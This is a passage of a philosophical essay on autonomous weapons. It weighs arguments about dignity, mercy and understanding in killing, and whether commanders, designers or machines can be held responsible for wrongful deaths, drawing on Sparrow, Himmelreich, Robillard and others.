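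The objection from respect still applies in the town, and Sparrow denies that saving lives settles the matter. In an interview with Ethics & International Affairs (2016), he imagines an army that could terrify its enemy into surrender by firebombing a kindergarten. He argues that this would be wrong even if it saved many lives, including those of enemy civilians, and he is right. But the army in his example kills children as a means of winning, whereas the weapon in the town is aimed at soldiers. His example shows that saving lives does not excuse everything, but it leaves open whether saving lives excuses using the weapon in the town.

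Sparrow also thinks that comparing weapons with soldiers sets the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow is not persuaded by civilians' own preferences either. Brian Williams claims that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone attacks on militants to the Pakistani army's far more destructive operations. Sparrow considers such consent close to coerced, because the people asking for it are the ones threatening civilians with both the drones and the army.

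He is right that the residents' preference would not justify attacking their town. But in the example the army is coming anyway, so it matters a great deal which method they would prefer. One can also take their side without adding up lives. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons while accepting just war theory's assumption that individual rights do not simply add up. Each resident could object on her own behalf if the army chose the method more likely to kill her. Because the average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises, she would have a different complaint if the weapon's errors fell mainly on people like her, for example because its sensors mistook farm tools for rifles.

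The remaining objection to killing by robot is that it wrongs enemy soldiers, whom the army may lawfully kill in any case. Sparrow concedes in the interview that meanings can change and that people may stop seeing killing by robot as disrespectful. People might also answer the survey differently if they knew the robot would spare 20 civilians. Enemy soldiers do have a claim to a respectful death, but it seems weaker than a civilian's claim not to be killed.

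### The freedom not to shoot

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not fire because a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". Shany and Shereshevsky take the story from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* and use it to build probably the most developed argument for leaving the decision to kill with humans.

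Peter Asaro argued that justice depends on human reason, so people cannot delegate it to automated processes. Alex Leveringhaus argued more specifically that a robot lacks the ability to do otherwise, in this case not to shoot, and he wanted to preserve that freedom when force is applied. Leveringhaus (2022) returns to this point when discussing the replacement of human agency with artificial agency.

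Shany and Shereshevsky connect this freedom to the structure of the law. International humanitarian law forbids some attacks and permits others, but it hardly ever requires anyone to attack. In a shorter essay, *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force* (2025), they describe the law as a ceiling on the harm in war. The harm soldiers do can stay well below that ceiling because they sometimes hold fire out of pity, for political reasons or for no clear reason at all. A weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds raises the harm to the ceiling, because it carries out every attack the law merely permits.

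Proof that the weapon kills fewer civilians does little to answer this argument, because the people human troops spare are mostly soldiers. Suppose that either the troops or the weapon could lawfully shoot 100 enemy soldiers in the town. The troops would kill 80 and let 20 go, while the weapon would kill all 100. The weapon would also halve civilian deaths from 40 to 20, so the total would be 120 dead either way.

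Designers might fix this by making the weapon hold fire in some cases where the law would let it shoot. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that such a weapon would weaken their argument, though they saw few signs that anyone planned to build one. They would still object to the loss of choice itself. They say that a life with dignity includes the sense that one's fate is not wholly fixed from outside, and that with an autonomous weapon neither attacker nor target can believe another outcome is possible. This objection is harder to accept, because a soldier under artillery fire also has nobody watching who might decide to spare him, and few people think that shelling him offends his dignity for that reason.

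Heller replies to the argument from mercy that soldiers who can feel compassion can also feel rage and hatred, and that they have human biases. Anyone who counts the enemies soldiers spare must also count the civilians they kill on purpose. Heller also argues that declining to kill lawful targets is more likely to dehumanise war than to humanise it, because of its unintended consequences. Orwell's decision to spare a man might have had such a consequence if that man shot somebody the next morning.

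Shany and Shereshevsky can say that they are defending choice, not kindness, so their argument survives even if some choices are ugly. But a soldier's freedom to act on a whim is not obviously worth 20 civilian lives, and they do not insist that it is. They reject an absolute ban and accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their objections.

Heller may also be wrong to treat mercy and rage as inseparable. Mercy requires only the power to hold fire, while rage does its damage when someone opens fire. An army could therefore build a weapon that shoots only when a person agrees and a machine has found no legal bar. Its operator could spare the man with the trousers but could not shoot a prisoner the machine had recognised as surrendering. Waiting for the operator would slow the weapon and require a radio link that the enemy could jam, and Sparrow lists speed and independence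 from such links among the main military reasons for wanting autonomy. The arrangement would also help only if the operator made the choice rather than approving whatever the machine proposed.

### Understanding what killing is

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer Heller by arguing that killing has a moral meaning only humans can understand. They do not claim that soldiers are even mostly good. The laws of war, they argue, developed around agents who understand this meaning and are known to be fallible. In their view, a machine is not such an agent, so people must not let it select particular human targets, and comparing its error rate with a soldier's does not address this objection.

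Heller objected that soldiers already kill people they have not individually chosen. In "reconnaissance by fire", for instance, troops shoot at a place where the enemy might be, without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that such soldiers still know what it is to kill a human being, and that the practice presumes someone who "understands and can take responsibility" for it. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain why more people in the town should die so that the killing is done by someone who understands death.

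Schwarz and Renic also fear that delegating the decision to kill will deaden the moral imagination of the people who delegate it and make war more brutal. Their earlier article *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who warned in the atomic age that people could be used "like screws in a machine" for acts whose effects they could neither see nor imagine. Anders thought they could never have approved of those acts if they had been able to picture them. The worry is that a commander who only has to set a target profile will find it easier to widen that profile next time.

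Heller complains that Schwarz and Renic never explain why machines that do not value life would make war more violent. He sees human beings as the cause of war's barbarity, and says that his view is a prediction that could fail, while theirs is an article of faith that no evidence could overturn. This is fair to only part of their case. The claim that killing calls for understanding is a moral one, so casualty figures cannot refute it. The claim that delegation dulls restraint is a prediction, and researchers could test it by checking whether units that rely on targeting software come to accept more civilian deaths. In the town, the trials have already settled that question for one battle, but they do not show what the same army will permit after ten years of fighting this way.

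Schwarz and Renic offer thin evidence for dulling, and it is somewhat awkward for their case. They cite an account of the American Maven system in which staff could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, clicking to accept one after another. But Maven is a decision-support system, so the example suggests that speed and routine can weaken restraint even when a human formally makes the decision. Shany and Shereshevsky think that even such a constrained choice would meet their concern about dignity, because the operator can still refuse, but it is doubtful how much the power to refuse matters when each target gets about 45 seconds.

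### Reliability and trustworthiness

Heller writes that armies should keep people in the loop if they cannot trust autonomous weapons, and remove people from it if they can. By trust he means confidence in a weapon's accuracy. Reliability in this sense is how often a system gets the right result in stated conditions, and a weapon may be very reliable without understanding anything. His critics' best answer is that trustworthiness is more than reliability. A thermometer can be reliable, but it would be strange to call it trustworthy in the way that a good nurse is. We trust people with the lives of others partly because they can understand the reasons behind a rule, respond to a reason that nobody had thought of, and answer for what they have done.

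Some of the value of understanding is practical. Suppose winter comes and people in the town start wearing cast-off army coats. A soldier who knows why the law protects civilians can work out that a coat no longer shows who is fighting. The weapon will keep matching coats to its profile unless its designers foresaw the problem, and nobody will be able to see this weakness in its excellent trial record. The example of the town leaves out this difficulty by treating the figures as certain, which no real army can do.

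The rest of the value of leaving the decision with humans does not depend on predicting anything. A soldier who kills a child by mistake can explain what he thought he saw, listen to the parents, recognise that he was wrong and feel guilty, and a weapon can do none of this. If human obligations cannot pass to a machine, as the ICRC (2018) holds, the army still owes each family an answer, even if autonomous weapons are proven to make fewer such mistakes.

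The soldiers' ability to understand reasons does not show that the army should send them, because they may fail to act on those reasons. An exhausted recruit may fire at a frightened mother and be able to explain perfectly well the next day why he should not have. Trustworthiness also includes reliability, and few patients would choose a surgeon who could account movingly for her mistakes over one who made half as many and said nothing. In the town as described, the 20 lives seem to outweigh what the weapon lacks. The case for the soldiers is much stronger when the figures are uncertain, because the army then needs someone on the spot who can notice that conditions have changed.

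If a person could properly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, the weapon itself might not have to be. The officer who sent it is the obvious candidate, unless Sparrow was right in 2007 that it would be unfair to blame anyone for what such a machine does.

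## The argument that no one can fairly be held responsible

The problem Sparrow raised with his aircraft example also arises outside war. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn for themselves can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

Matthias begins with ordinary devices. When one causes harm, he blames whoever had control. A manufacturer hands control to buyers by telling them what the device will do, often in a manual. If someone burns down a house while using a candle properly, Matthias blames the person who lit it. If the candle explodes, he blames the manufacturer, because nobody expects a candle to explode and the owner could do little about it.

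Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and the code correct, and that the rover relied on experience it had gained on Mars. Matthias also imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child.

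Matthias thinks the programmer has gradually lost control and become a "creator of software organisms". Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every instruction. A neural network stores what it has learned across a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so engineers have to test how it behaves. A system that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, may keep changing while it is in use, so the tests go out of date. It must also make mistakes to improve.

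Matthias's examples prove less than he claims. In one, a self-adjusting lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody could have predicted that failure, but anyone who installs a lift that learns by trial and error knows that it will sometimes keep people waiting. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. But blame does not usually require certainty. A man who fires a rifle into a wood where people sometimes walk is to blame if he hits someone, even though he could not have known that he would. Much of the dispute about autonomous weapons is over whether foreseeing a rate of error is enough to make someone responsible for a particular error that nobody could foresee.

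### Sparrow's argument in steps

When an accident is nobody's fault, society can share the cost, for example through insurance. Sparrow thinks that killing in war is different. His 2007 argument can be set out like this:

1. A war is just only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, especially the deaths of civilians.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the only candidates are its programmers, the commander who sent it and the weapon itself.
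3. We cannot fairly hold careful programmers responsible, because they could neither predict nor control the weapon's choice.
4. We cannot fairly hold the commander responsible, because the orders did not determine that choice.
5. We cannot hold the weapon responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for the death.
7. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

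Sparrow gives several reasons for the opening premise. Relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. The rule of distinction tells attackers whom they may target, so it presupposes that there is someone to obey it. If courts could not identify war criminals, they could not prosecute them, and the effects on how people fight would be disastrous. A weapon fails Sparrow's condition only if its nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes, so he does not require a culprit for every accident.

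The argument applies only to future machines, and Champagne and Tonkens (2013) point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that it covers few of those. The machine must truly choose for itself yet feel neither pleasure nor pain, and they thought no military robot of their day qualified. Sparrow accepts that an army could avoid the problem for a while by having a person approve every attack, but he does not expect armies to keep doing so.

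### The programmers

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing programmers who were not negligent. One is that they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepts that risk by using it. But this leaves no gap in responsibility, because whoever sends the weapon into battle would be responsible instead.

His more important reason is that a weapon that learns from experience may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. But parents escape blame largely because their grown children can understand right and wrong and take the blame themselves, which a weapon never can. A programmer is more like someone who trains and sells guard dogs. If a dog mauls a visitor, we ask what the trainer taught it, how he tested it and what he told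 the buyer.

Sparrow also claims that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less responsible its makers are. This overlooks their choice to make it so unpredictable. An engineer who lets a weapon keep learning in the field, knowing that nobody can test what it will become, may be careless in doing so. Unpredictability is a stronger excuse for engineers who kept the weapon's behaviour within limits they could test, and the less predictable the weapon, the harder it is to believe that they released it carefully.

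### The commander

An artillery officer accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow holds the officer responsible for the people they kill. He grants that the same would be true of an autonomous weapon that was merely unpredictable. But he thinks a weapon that selects its own targets is different, because it *could* attack something other than what the officer intended, in a stronger sense than a shell could. He admits that the nature of this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious". He argues that at some point the weapon is really choosing, and that the commander no longer controls whom it kills.

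The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies by defining control. On his definition, a commander controls whether an outcome *x* happens if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave the order, *x* would happen in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she did not give it, *x* would not happen in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a large region, out of radio contact, and attack legitimate targets. It mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. She did not control whether it bombed those particular soldiers, because in a similar situation it might have found other targets or none. But she did control whether there was a risk of it bombing someone, since she could have kept it on the ground. Himmelreich argues that control over the risk satisfies the control condition for responsibility.

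Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who has two captives and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer cannot control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Because the killer has evil intentions and the commander may not, Himmelreich adds a second case. The leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one of the rangers die. The leader wanted them to live, but still has to answer for the decision to take the risk.

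This removes the simplest reason for excusing the commander, that she had no control. It also challenges what Sparrow says about artillery. An officer who fires a hundred shells does not control where each one lands, so if control over the risk is enough to make the officer responsible, the drone's commander cannot be excused just because she lacks control over each target. Sparrow has to show that the weapon's own choice removes the commander's responsibility for the deaths.

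The commander must also have known, or been in a position to know, what might happen. Himmelreich thinks this condition is easy to satisfy, since anyone can foresee that mistakes might happen. But that standard is too weak, because by it every parent can foresee that a child might do something terrible. The condition should depend on how likely the mistake was and what evidence of it the commander had. For ordinary errors, test results can provide that evidence. Suppose tests show that each attack has a probability *p* of wrongly hitting civilians, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in *n* attacks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.004, the chance is 0.4 per cent for one attack but about 87 per cent for 500. A commander who plans 500 attacks cannot plausibly say that she expected none of them to go wrong.

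The surrender case in Sparrow's paper is harder, because the aircraft correctly identifies the soldiers and might even want revenge. Himmelreich thinks his own argument applies to malicious machines too. The part about control does, since the commander could still have withheld the aircraft. But if nothing in the tests suggested that it could form such a motive, her ignorance is a much better excuse.

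Himmelreich argues that the commander may have to explain herself and perhaps apologise, but whether she is also blameworthy depends on whether she was negligent or reckless. His argument applies only to someone who had a real choice about using the weapon, so if a junior officer launches it under orders, responsibility may lie further up the chain of command. Whether a court could convict any of these people is a separate question, because most serious crimes require a particular mental element.

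He thinks the commander is responsible for taking the risk, not for the deaths of those particular soldiers. Other philosophers would go further and trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, as we do when we blame a drunk driver for a crash he was too drunk to avoid. Sparrow might object that the soldiers' families want someone to answer for the deaths, not just for the risk. But the artillery officer, too, can only explain why it was right or wrong to fire, and Sparrow accepts that as responsibility.

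### The machine

Sparrow argues that holding someone morally responsible means thinking that praise or blame, and so reward or punishment, would be appropriate. He thinks that imprisoning a robot, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people could take seriously. If a victim's family asked whether the robot had suffered enough, we could not satisfy them by replying that nobody had oiled its gears or that it had been unable to go online to play chess. For the treatment to count as punishment, we would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent.

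Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. If one did, it would be a person in the moral sense, and there would be little point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers, because its death would matter as much as theirs.

Champagne and Tonkens answer the objection that courts already punish companies, which feel nothing, by arguing that a fine works only because it hurts people with a stake in the company. They also deny that correcting a robot's software would be enough, because the first killing would go unpunished even if the correction prevented another.

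Sparrow's claim about suffering is less secure than the conclusion he draws from it, that a machine cannot be held responsible. He concedes in a note that punishment meant to reform an offender may not need to cause suffering. Children can suffer, yet he thinks they are not responsible for killing in war, because they do not fully understand what they are doing. For the same reason, a weapon that cannot understand why killing prisoners is wrong cannot be blamed for doing so, whether or not it can feel anything.

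If the weapon is not a candidate for responsibility, however, it is hard to see how it can replace the commander as the one responsible. In another note, Sparrow explains that we readily hold whoever uses a weapon of mass destruction responsible for all the deaths because that person could expect civilians to die and nobody else is a plausible candidate. The same may be true of a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon with a known error rate.

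### Child soldiers

Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to explain how a commander could escape responsibility for a weapon's actions even though the weapon is not responsible either. Children make real decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control what they do. But children do not understand killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. He allows that they may be reliable, since a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular person than a bomb dropped from a great height. He thinks there is a grey area between simple tools and full moral agents, and that intelligent weapons are likely to enter it and stay there for the foreseeable future.

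Simpson and Müller agree that the grey area exists. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller think nobody was fully responsible for his death if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But they deny that people who arm children can use the same excuse. The Lord's Resistance Army, led by Joseph Kony, abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Kony and the adult lieutenants who helped him are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out.

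Simpson and Müller add the example of a learner driver because Kony wanted unjust killings, and his intentions alone might seem to explain why he is responsible. Giving a learner the keys and letting him drive off alone is negligent, even on an innocent errand, and the fact that he can almost drive does not excuse whoever gave him the keys.

The comparison with children therefore seems to count against Sparrow's argument. Someone who gives a weapon to an agent that is not competent to use it is responsible for what follows, even if the agent is partly independent. It is fair to hold an adult who arms a child responsible, because he is to blame for his own decision to do so.

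The reply is weaker when the weapon has done well in proper tests. Kony and the car's owner are at fault because they know that the child or the learner is not ready. If tests show that a weapon makes fewer errors than soldiers do, using it may be reasonable. But unlike a learner who passes the driving test, the weapon does not become responsible for its own actions. Good testing can clear the people involved of negligence and leave no one else to blame. Simpson and Müller accept that a smaller gap remains, because there may be nobody to blame for a death if the weapon met the tolerance level that morality requires.

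### Accepting the blame in advance

An army could declare that the commander will take the blame for whatever its autonomous weapons do. Sparrow thought this would risk punishing officers for things they could not control. He concluded that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who has to take responsibility.

Champagne and Tonkens think consent could remove the unfairness to the officer. They propose that a senior person, such as a general or a president, sign a "blank check" before the weapons go into action, accepting the blame or praise for anything the weapons do. They compare this to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' actions as part of the job, even when nobody can trace those actions to her. Accepting this responsibility would be a condition of holding the office. They do not endorse autonomous weapons, and they add that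 the weapons should not be used if nobody is willing to sign.

A general who knowingly accepts responsibility in advance has less to complain about than one whom the army picks out afterwards. She also has a strong reason to insist on good tests, and the victims' families know whom to hold responsible. But her consent may not be entirely free if refusing would end her career, and she agrees to bear the consequences without knowing how serious they will be.

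But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy. Blaming a person means holding that she did something wrong without a good excuse, and an earlier promise cannot make that true. If the general used the weapon recklessly, she is to blame whether or not she signed anything, and her signature does not make her conduct wrong if she took every reasonable precaution. Champagne and Tonkens appeal to medical research, where they think informed consent transfers some responsibility to the participants. A volunteer in a drug trial may give up the right to complain about a known side effect, but that does not make the side effect her fault.

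Champagne and Tonkens expect a slightly different objection, that people can be morally responsible only for what they helped to cause. They suggest dropping that requirement for automated warfare. But a general who orders the weapon into battle does help to cause the deaths, though she may not be at fault. Her signature can oblige her to resign, pay compensation or go to prison. Her consent makes it less unfair to punish her, but it does not make her deserve punishment.

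### An explanation or a culprit

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), distinguishes having to answer for a harm from deserving blame for it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can ask him to explain what happened, assure them that he took care and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener argues that a person owes such an answer if he caused a kind of harm he had a duty to guard against, even if he did everything the duty required.

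If the lorry drives itself, many people may owe an answer, including the engineers, the testers and the officials who checked that it met safety standards. Kiener therefore thinks that artificial intelligence leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few, and that the difficulty is how to deal with them all. The same would be true of an autonomous weapon. A victim's family might receive letters from a dozen people, each saying that someone else made the crucial decision. An army could avoid this by naming one officer in advance to collect the facts and give the explanation. That would be a good use for the blank cheque, even if it cannot create blame.

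*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than to the technology. This is plausible for legal accountability, because states write the rules on whom courts can punish and whom victims can sue. But it does not solve the moral problem, because no institution can make someone a wrongdoer if everyone took proper care.

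Whether Sparrow's opening premise is convincing depends on the distinction between answering for a death and deserving blame for it. If a just war requires only that someone owe the families an honest explanation, the premise is convincing, but commanders and designers can usually meet that requirement. If a just war requires that someone be to blame for each wrongful death, the premise is too demanding. A soldier who has taken every precaution may still mistake a civilian for a fighter in the dark, and few people think this makes it wrong to send soldiers to war. Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap uses a similar comparison. On his definition, there is a gap only if nobody is responsible for what the machine did but a human who did the same thing would have been. If a soldier would have been blameless for the same mistake, the machine has not created a new gap in blame.

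Sparrow can answer that blameless killings by soldiers are exceptions, whereas with autonomous weapons they would be typical. But if a weapon often kills wrongly in ways that nobody can anticipate, its users will soon know this, and they will be to blame if they keep using it. The difficult case is a weapon with a low, known error rate that kills fewer civilians than soldiers would. Its users might be justified in using it repeatedly, and then almost all the wrongful deaths it caused would be nobody's fault. The victims' families would get an explanation but have no one to condemn, which the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap". That is a real loss to them, but it seems a poor reason to choose soldiers who would kill more civilians and sometimes be to blame for it.

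Most of these replies do not challenge Sparrow's assumption that the weapon makes a choice that is not simply its designers' own. The philosopher Michael Robillard rejects it, arguing that a programmed weapon only carries out choices that people have already made.

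## The argument that a programmed weapon carries out its designers' choices

Sparrow's aircraft makes its own decisions, which supposedly excuses the people behind it, yet the aircraft is not responsible for those decisions either. Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, calls this idea incoherent. He thinks an autonomous weapon must be either a genuine agent or a kind of institution that people have built from hardware and software instead of offices and staff.

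### Robillard's dilemma

A shorter version, Robillard's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, contains the whole argument:

1. An autonomous weapon either is or is not an agent in the morally relevant sense. Such an agent can guide itself by moral and factual reasons, can bear responsibility, and can have rights or interests.
2. If the weapon is an agent, it is responsible for what it does in proportion to its autonomy, like anyone else involved. It may also have rights, so switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight could be a serious wrong.
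3. If the weapon is not an agent, the people behind it are responsible. How responsible they are depends on what they knew or should have known about the harm, and on how far they could have acted otherwise.
4. If no rational agent could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident, like the unforeseeable failure of any other weapon. Nobody is morally responsible for it, and this is not a special problem.
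5. So autonomous weapons do not create a troubling gap in responsibility.

Robillard believes these weapons are not agents, though he concedes he could be wrong about machines that learn. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) similarly argues that near-future weapons can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes, because they "inherit their goals from us".

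Some writers would rather hold the machine responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes "machine guilt", an internal state that makes a robot revise its picture of a situation after making the wrong choice. This might make robots easier to correct, but correcting a robot is different from blaming it. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, compares retraining a harmful system to retraining a dangerous dog.

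### Between a tool and an agent

Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a problem for the claim of incoherence. If child soldiers can make real decisions without being fully responsible for them, the idea of a weapon that does the same is not incoherent. Robillard's definition of an agent also combines traits that can exist separately, since a guard dog has interests but cannot bear responsibility.

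Robillard can drop the charge of incoherence and keep most of his argument. He only needs to ask whether the weapon can bear responsibility and, if it cannot, assign it to the people who made and used the weapon. Sparrow would find a responsibility gap here only if the weapon's partial autonomy reduced those people's responsibility without making the weapon responsible.

Oimann (2023) argues in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to share out. This counts against the idea, suggested by Robillard's talk of proportions, that if a weapon is 40 per cent autonomous, 40 per cent of the responsibility passes to it and disappears because it cannot bear any. If two men push a car off a cliff and it crushes a house, each can be fully responsible for the damage. In the same way, a commander can be fully responsible for sending out a partly autonomous weapon.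 The weapon's autonomy may give her a better excuse by making its behaviour harder to predict, but that excuse is based on her not knowing what the weapon would do.

### Software and an office full of people

Robillard, a veteran of the Iraq war, wrote a popular version of the argument, *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* (The New York Times, 2018). He asks readers to imagine a group of people carrying out by hand exactly the procedure that a weapon's software would follow. He then asks whether such an army would be any less troubling than the robot, and whether we would want to ban it.

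In an imaginary office, one clerk measures the vehicle in a photograph, another compares its outline with a catalogue and a third adds up the scores. If the total passes a threshold, a fourth tells a gun crew to fire. We would ask who wrote the procedure, who approved it and who put it to use, and nobody would say that the office itself had chosen the target. Robillard thinks we should ask the same questions about a programmed weapon.

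Armies already work somewhat like this. *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a forum post by someone who served in a field artillery unit, describes a fire mission as a series of people doing their separate jobs correctly, none of whom stops to consider whether the killing is moral.

Robillard claims that it makes no moral difference whether a procedure runs in software or in an office, but the choice affects who might be to blame. Suppose the clerk who measures vehicles sees that one is a school bus. She can object, and if she says nothing she is partly to blame for what follows. Replacing her with software removes a chance to stop the attack and a person who might have been at fault. Robillard could reply that the clerks in his example see only numbers. The office would then be much more like the software, but whoever arranged for people to kill without knowing it would bear heavy responsibility.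 The comparison gives us good reason to examine the designers' part closely, but it does not show that automating the office leaves everyone's responsibility unchanged.

He also uses the comparison to question a ban, arguing that if people could carry out the same procedure, it is hard to say what policymakers should prohibit. This argument is less persuasive, because the law often forbids one way of doing something and permits others.

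### The danger of excusing designers

Robillard's main worry is practical. When a weapon kills wrongly, the people who made and used it should examine what they did so that they can prevent it from happening again, but they have less reason to do so if they think of the weapon's behaviour as cut off from their own decisions. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* similarly warns that commanders may use machines as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement.

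There is some evidence that people do see machines this way. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on how people oversee artificial intelligence, and the results suggested that participants treated the system as a moral agent. That makes Robillard's fear more plausible, but it does not show that philosophers who write about responsibility gaps make engineers less careful.

Insisting that someone must be to blame can lead to blaming the wrong person. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest a system who takes the blame for failures that a much wider organisation caused. An army that needs a culprit may find it easier to punish the junior soldier who activated the weapon than to investigate the company that built it.

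### Burri, Kershnar and the start button

Robillard names Susanne Burri and Stephen Kershnar as holding similar views, but their arguments are mainly about whether autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, Burri (2018) denies that a targeting decision is always morally flawed just because a weapon made it. She rejects four arguments for that idea, hoping to free attention for more important problems. Kershnar argues that the weapons pose no special moral problem because they need not violate the rights of attackers, defenders or third parties. Van der Linden (2015), reviewing *Killing by Remote Control*, which includes Kershnar's essay, complains that the collection includes too little about the spread of such weapons and what else the money could have bought. Even if Burri and Kershnar are right, a permissible weapon could still kill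 a civilian by mistake and leave nobody to blame.

Calderonio (2025) argues in *The Start Button Problem* that a machine has no will of its own with which to oppose a command, unlike a person, who can choose to stay in bed when an alarm clock rings. He imagines an automated car factory that starts only when a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots make a substitute and build a car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to do this, because their program allowed for adaptation from the start. Similarly, he argues that a machine that refuses orders at random is carrying out the wishes of the programmer who added that feature.

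Calderonio applies this to Sparrow's commander. Like Himmelreich, he thinks her power to withhold the weapon gave her enough control, and he concludes that we can blame her for its mistakes. Wood (2024) makes the simpler point that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for deciding to deploy an autonomous weapon.

But someone who starts a process does not control everything it does. If the factory's substitute part fails and kills a driver, the worker who pressed the button could have prevented the death by staying at home, but so could the electrician who connected the power. Calderonio himself says it may be too much to hold the worker entirely responsible. He is also unsure how to judge harm that appears months or years after someone starts a machine, although he leans towards holding that person responsible.

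The start button is also weak evidence that *designers* are responsible. Calderonio accepts in a footnote that Sparrow's comparison of programmers to the parents of grown children is probably still right. He rejects it only for users, who must keep giving the machine instructions.

### Causing, choosing and being to blame

The claim that a weapon "reflects its designers' choices" can mean that they caused what it did, that they chose it, or that they are to blame for it. Goetze uses a story that helps separate these meanings. Paul Scharre led a sniper team in Afghanistan that saw a small girl scouting for the Taliban and reporting the team's position by radio. Nobody suggested shooting her, although Scharre says the law would have permitted it. He worries that a weapon built only to comply with the law would have fired. Goetze also imagines a drone that mistakes a village for an enemy compound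 and kills a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie.

If a drone killed either girl, its designers would have helped to *cause* her death, because she would have lived if they had built it differently. But this test is so easy to meet that an engineer's calculus teacher might meet it too. For Goetze, too, blame requires control and knowledge as well as causation.

Saying that the designers *chose* the death is a stronger claim. If they discussed child scouts and decided that the drone should attack them, they chose such killings, even with no particular girl in mind. If they wrote a rule for attacking anyone who directs enemy fire and never thought about children, they chose a rule that happens to cover her. Goetze imagines a developer who thinks it wrong to kill child soldiers, tries to prevent it and is horrified when her drone does it. It would be strange to say that the drone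 was carrying out her choice. It is even harder to say whether engineers choose what a weapon learns from examples.

Users' choices can vary in the same way. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2025) distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from those to which a person hands over the exercise of will. A commander who wants a known type of radar destroyed can use a weapon to extend her will, but she seems closer to handing over its exercise if she sends the weapon to find whatever seems worth attacking.

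The table applies the three claims to the two girls.

| What happened | Did the designers cause it? | Did they choose it? | Are they to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone kills the scout, as its designers intended in such cases | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rule was wrong and they had no good excuse |
| The drone kills the scout under a general rule, and its designers never considered children | Yes | They chose only the rule | Yes, if they should have considered children |
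| The drone misidentifies the girl with the walkie-talkie after careful design and honest tests | Yes | They accepted some risk of error | Probably not, if the risk was reasonable |
| The drone misidentifies her after a tester concealed similar errors | Yes | They accepted some risk of error | The tester is; the others may not be |

The designers caused the death in every row, but in some rows they may not be to blame, so causing a death is not enough for blame. Choosing to take a risk is not enough either, because designers who set a decision threshold must accept some errors, and they may have good reasons for where they set it. Robillard largely respects these distinctions when he asks what people knew and could have done, but the title of his newspaper essay makes them easier to forget.

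### What weapon designers owe

The philosophers John Forge and Jai Galliott both think designers can be responsible for what their weapons do. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), they disagree about whether a decent person may design weapons at all.

Forge distinguishes three kinds of purpose. The primary purpose of an assault rifle is to kill or harm people. Stopping an incident by threatening to shoot is a derivative purpose, because it works only if the rifle can kill. Holding a flower in the barrel is a secondary purpose, unrelated to the rifle's design. Forge holds designers responsible for the primary purpose, and so for providing a means to kill.

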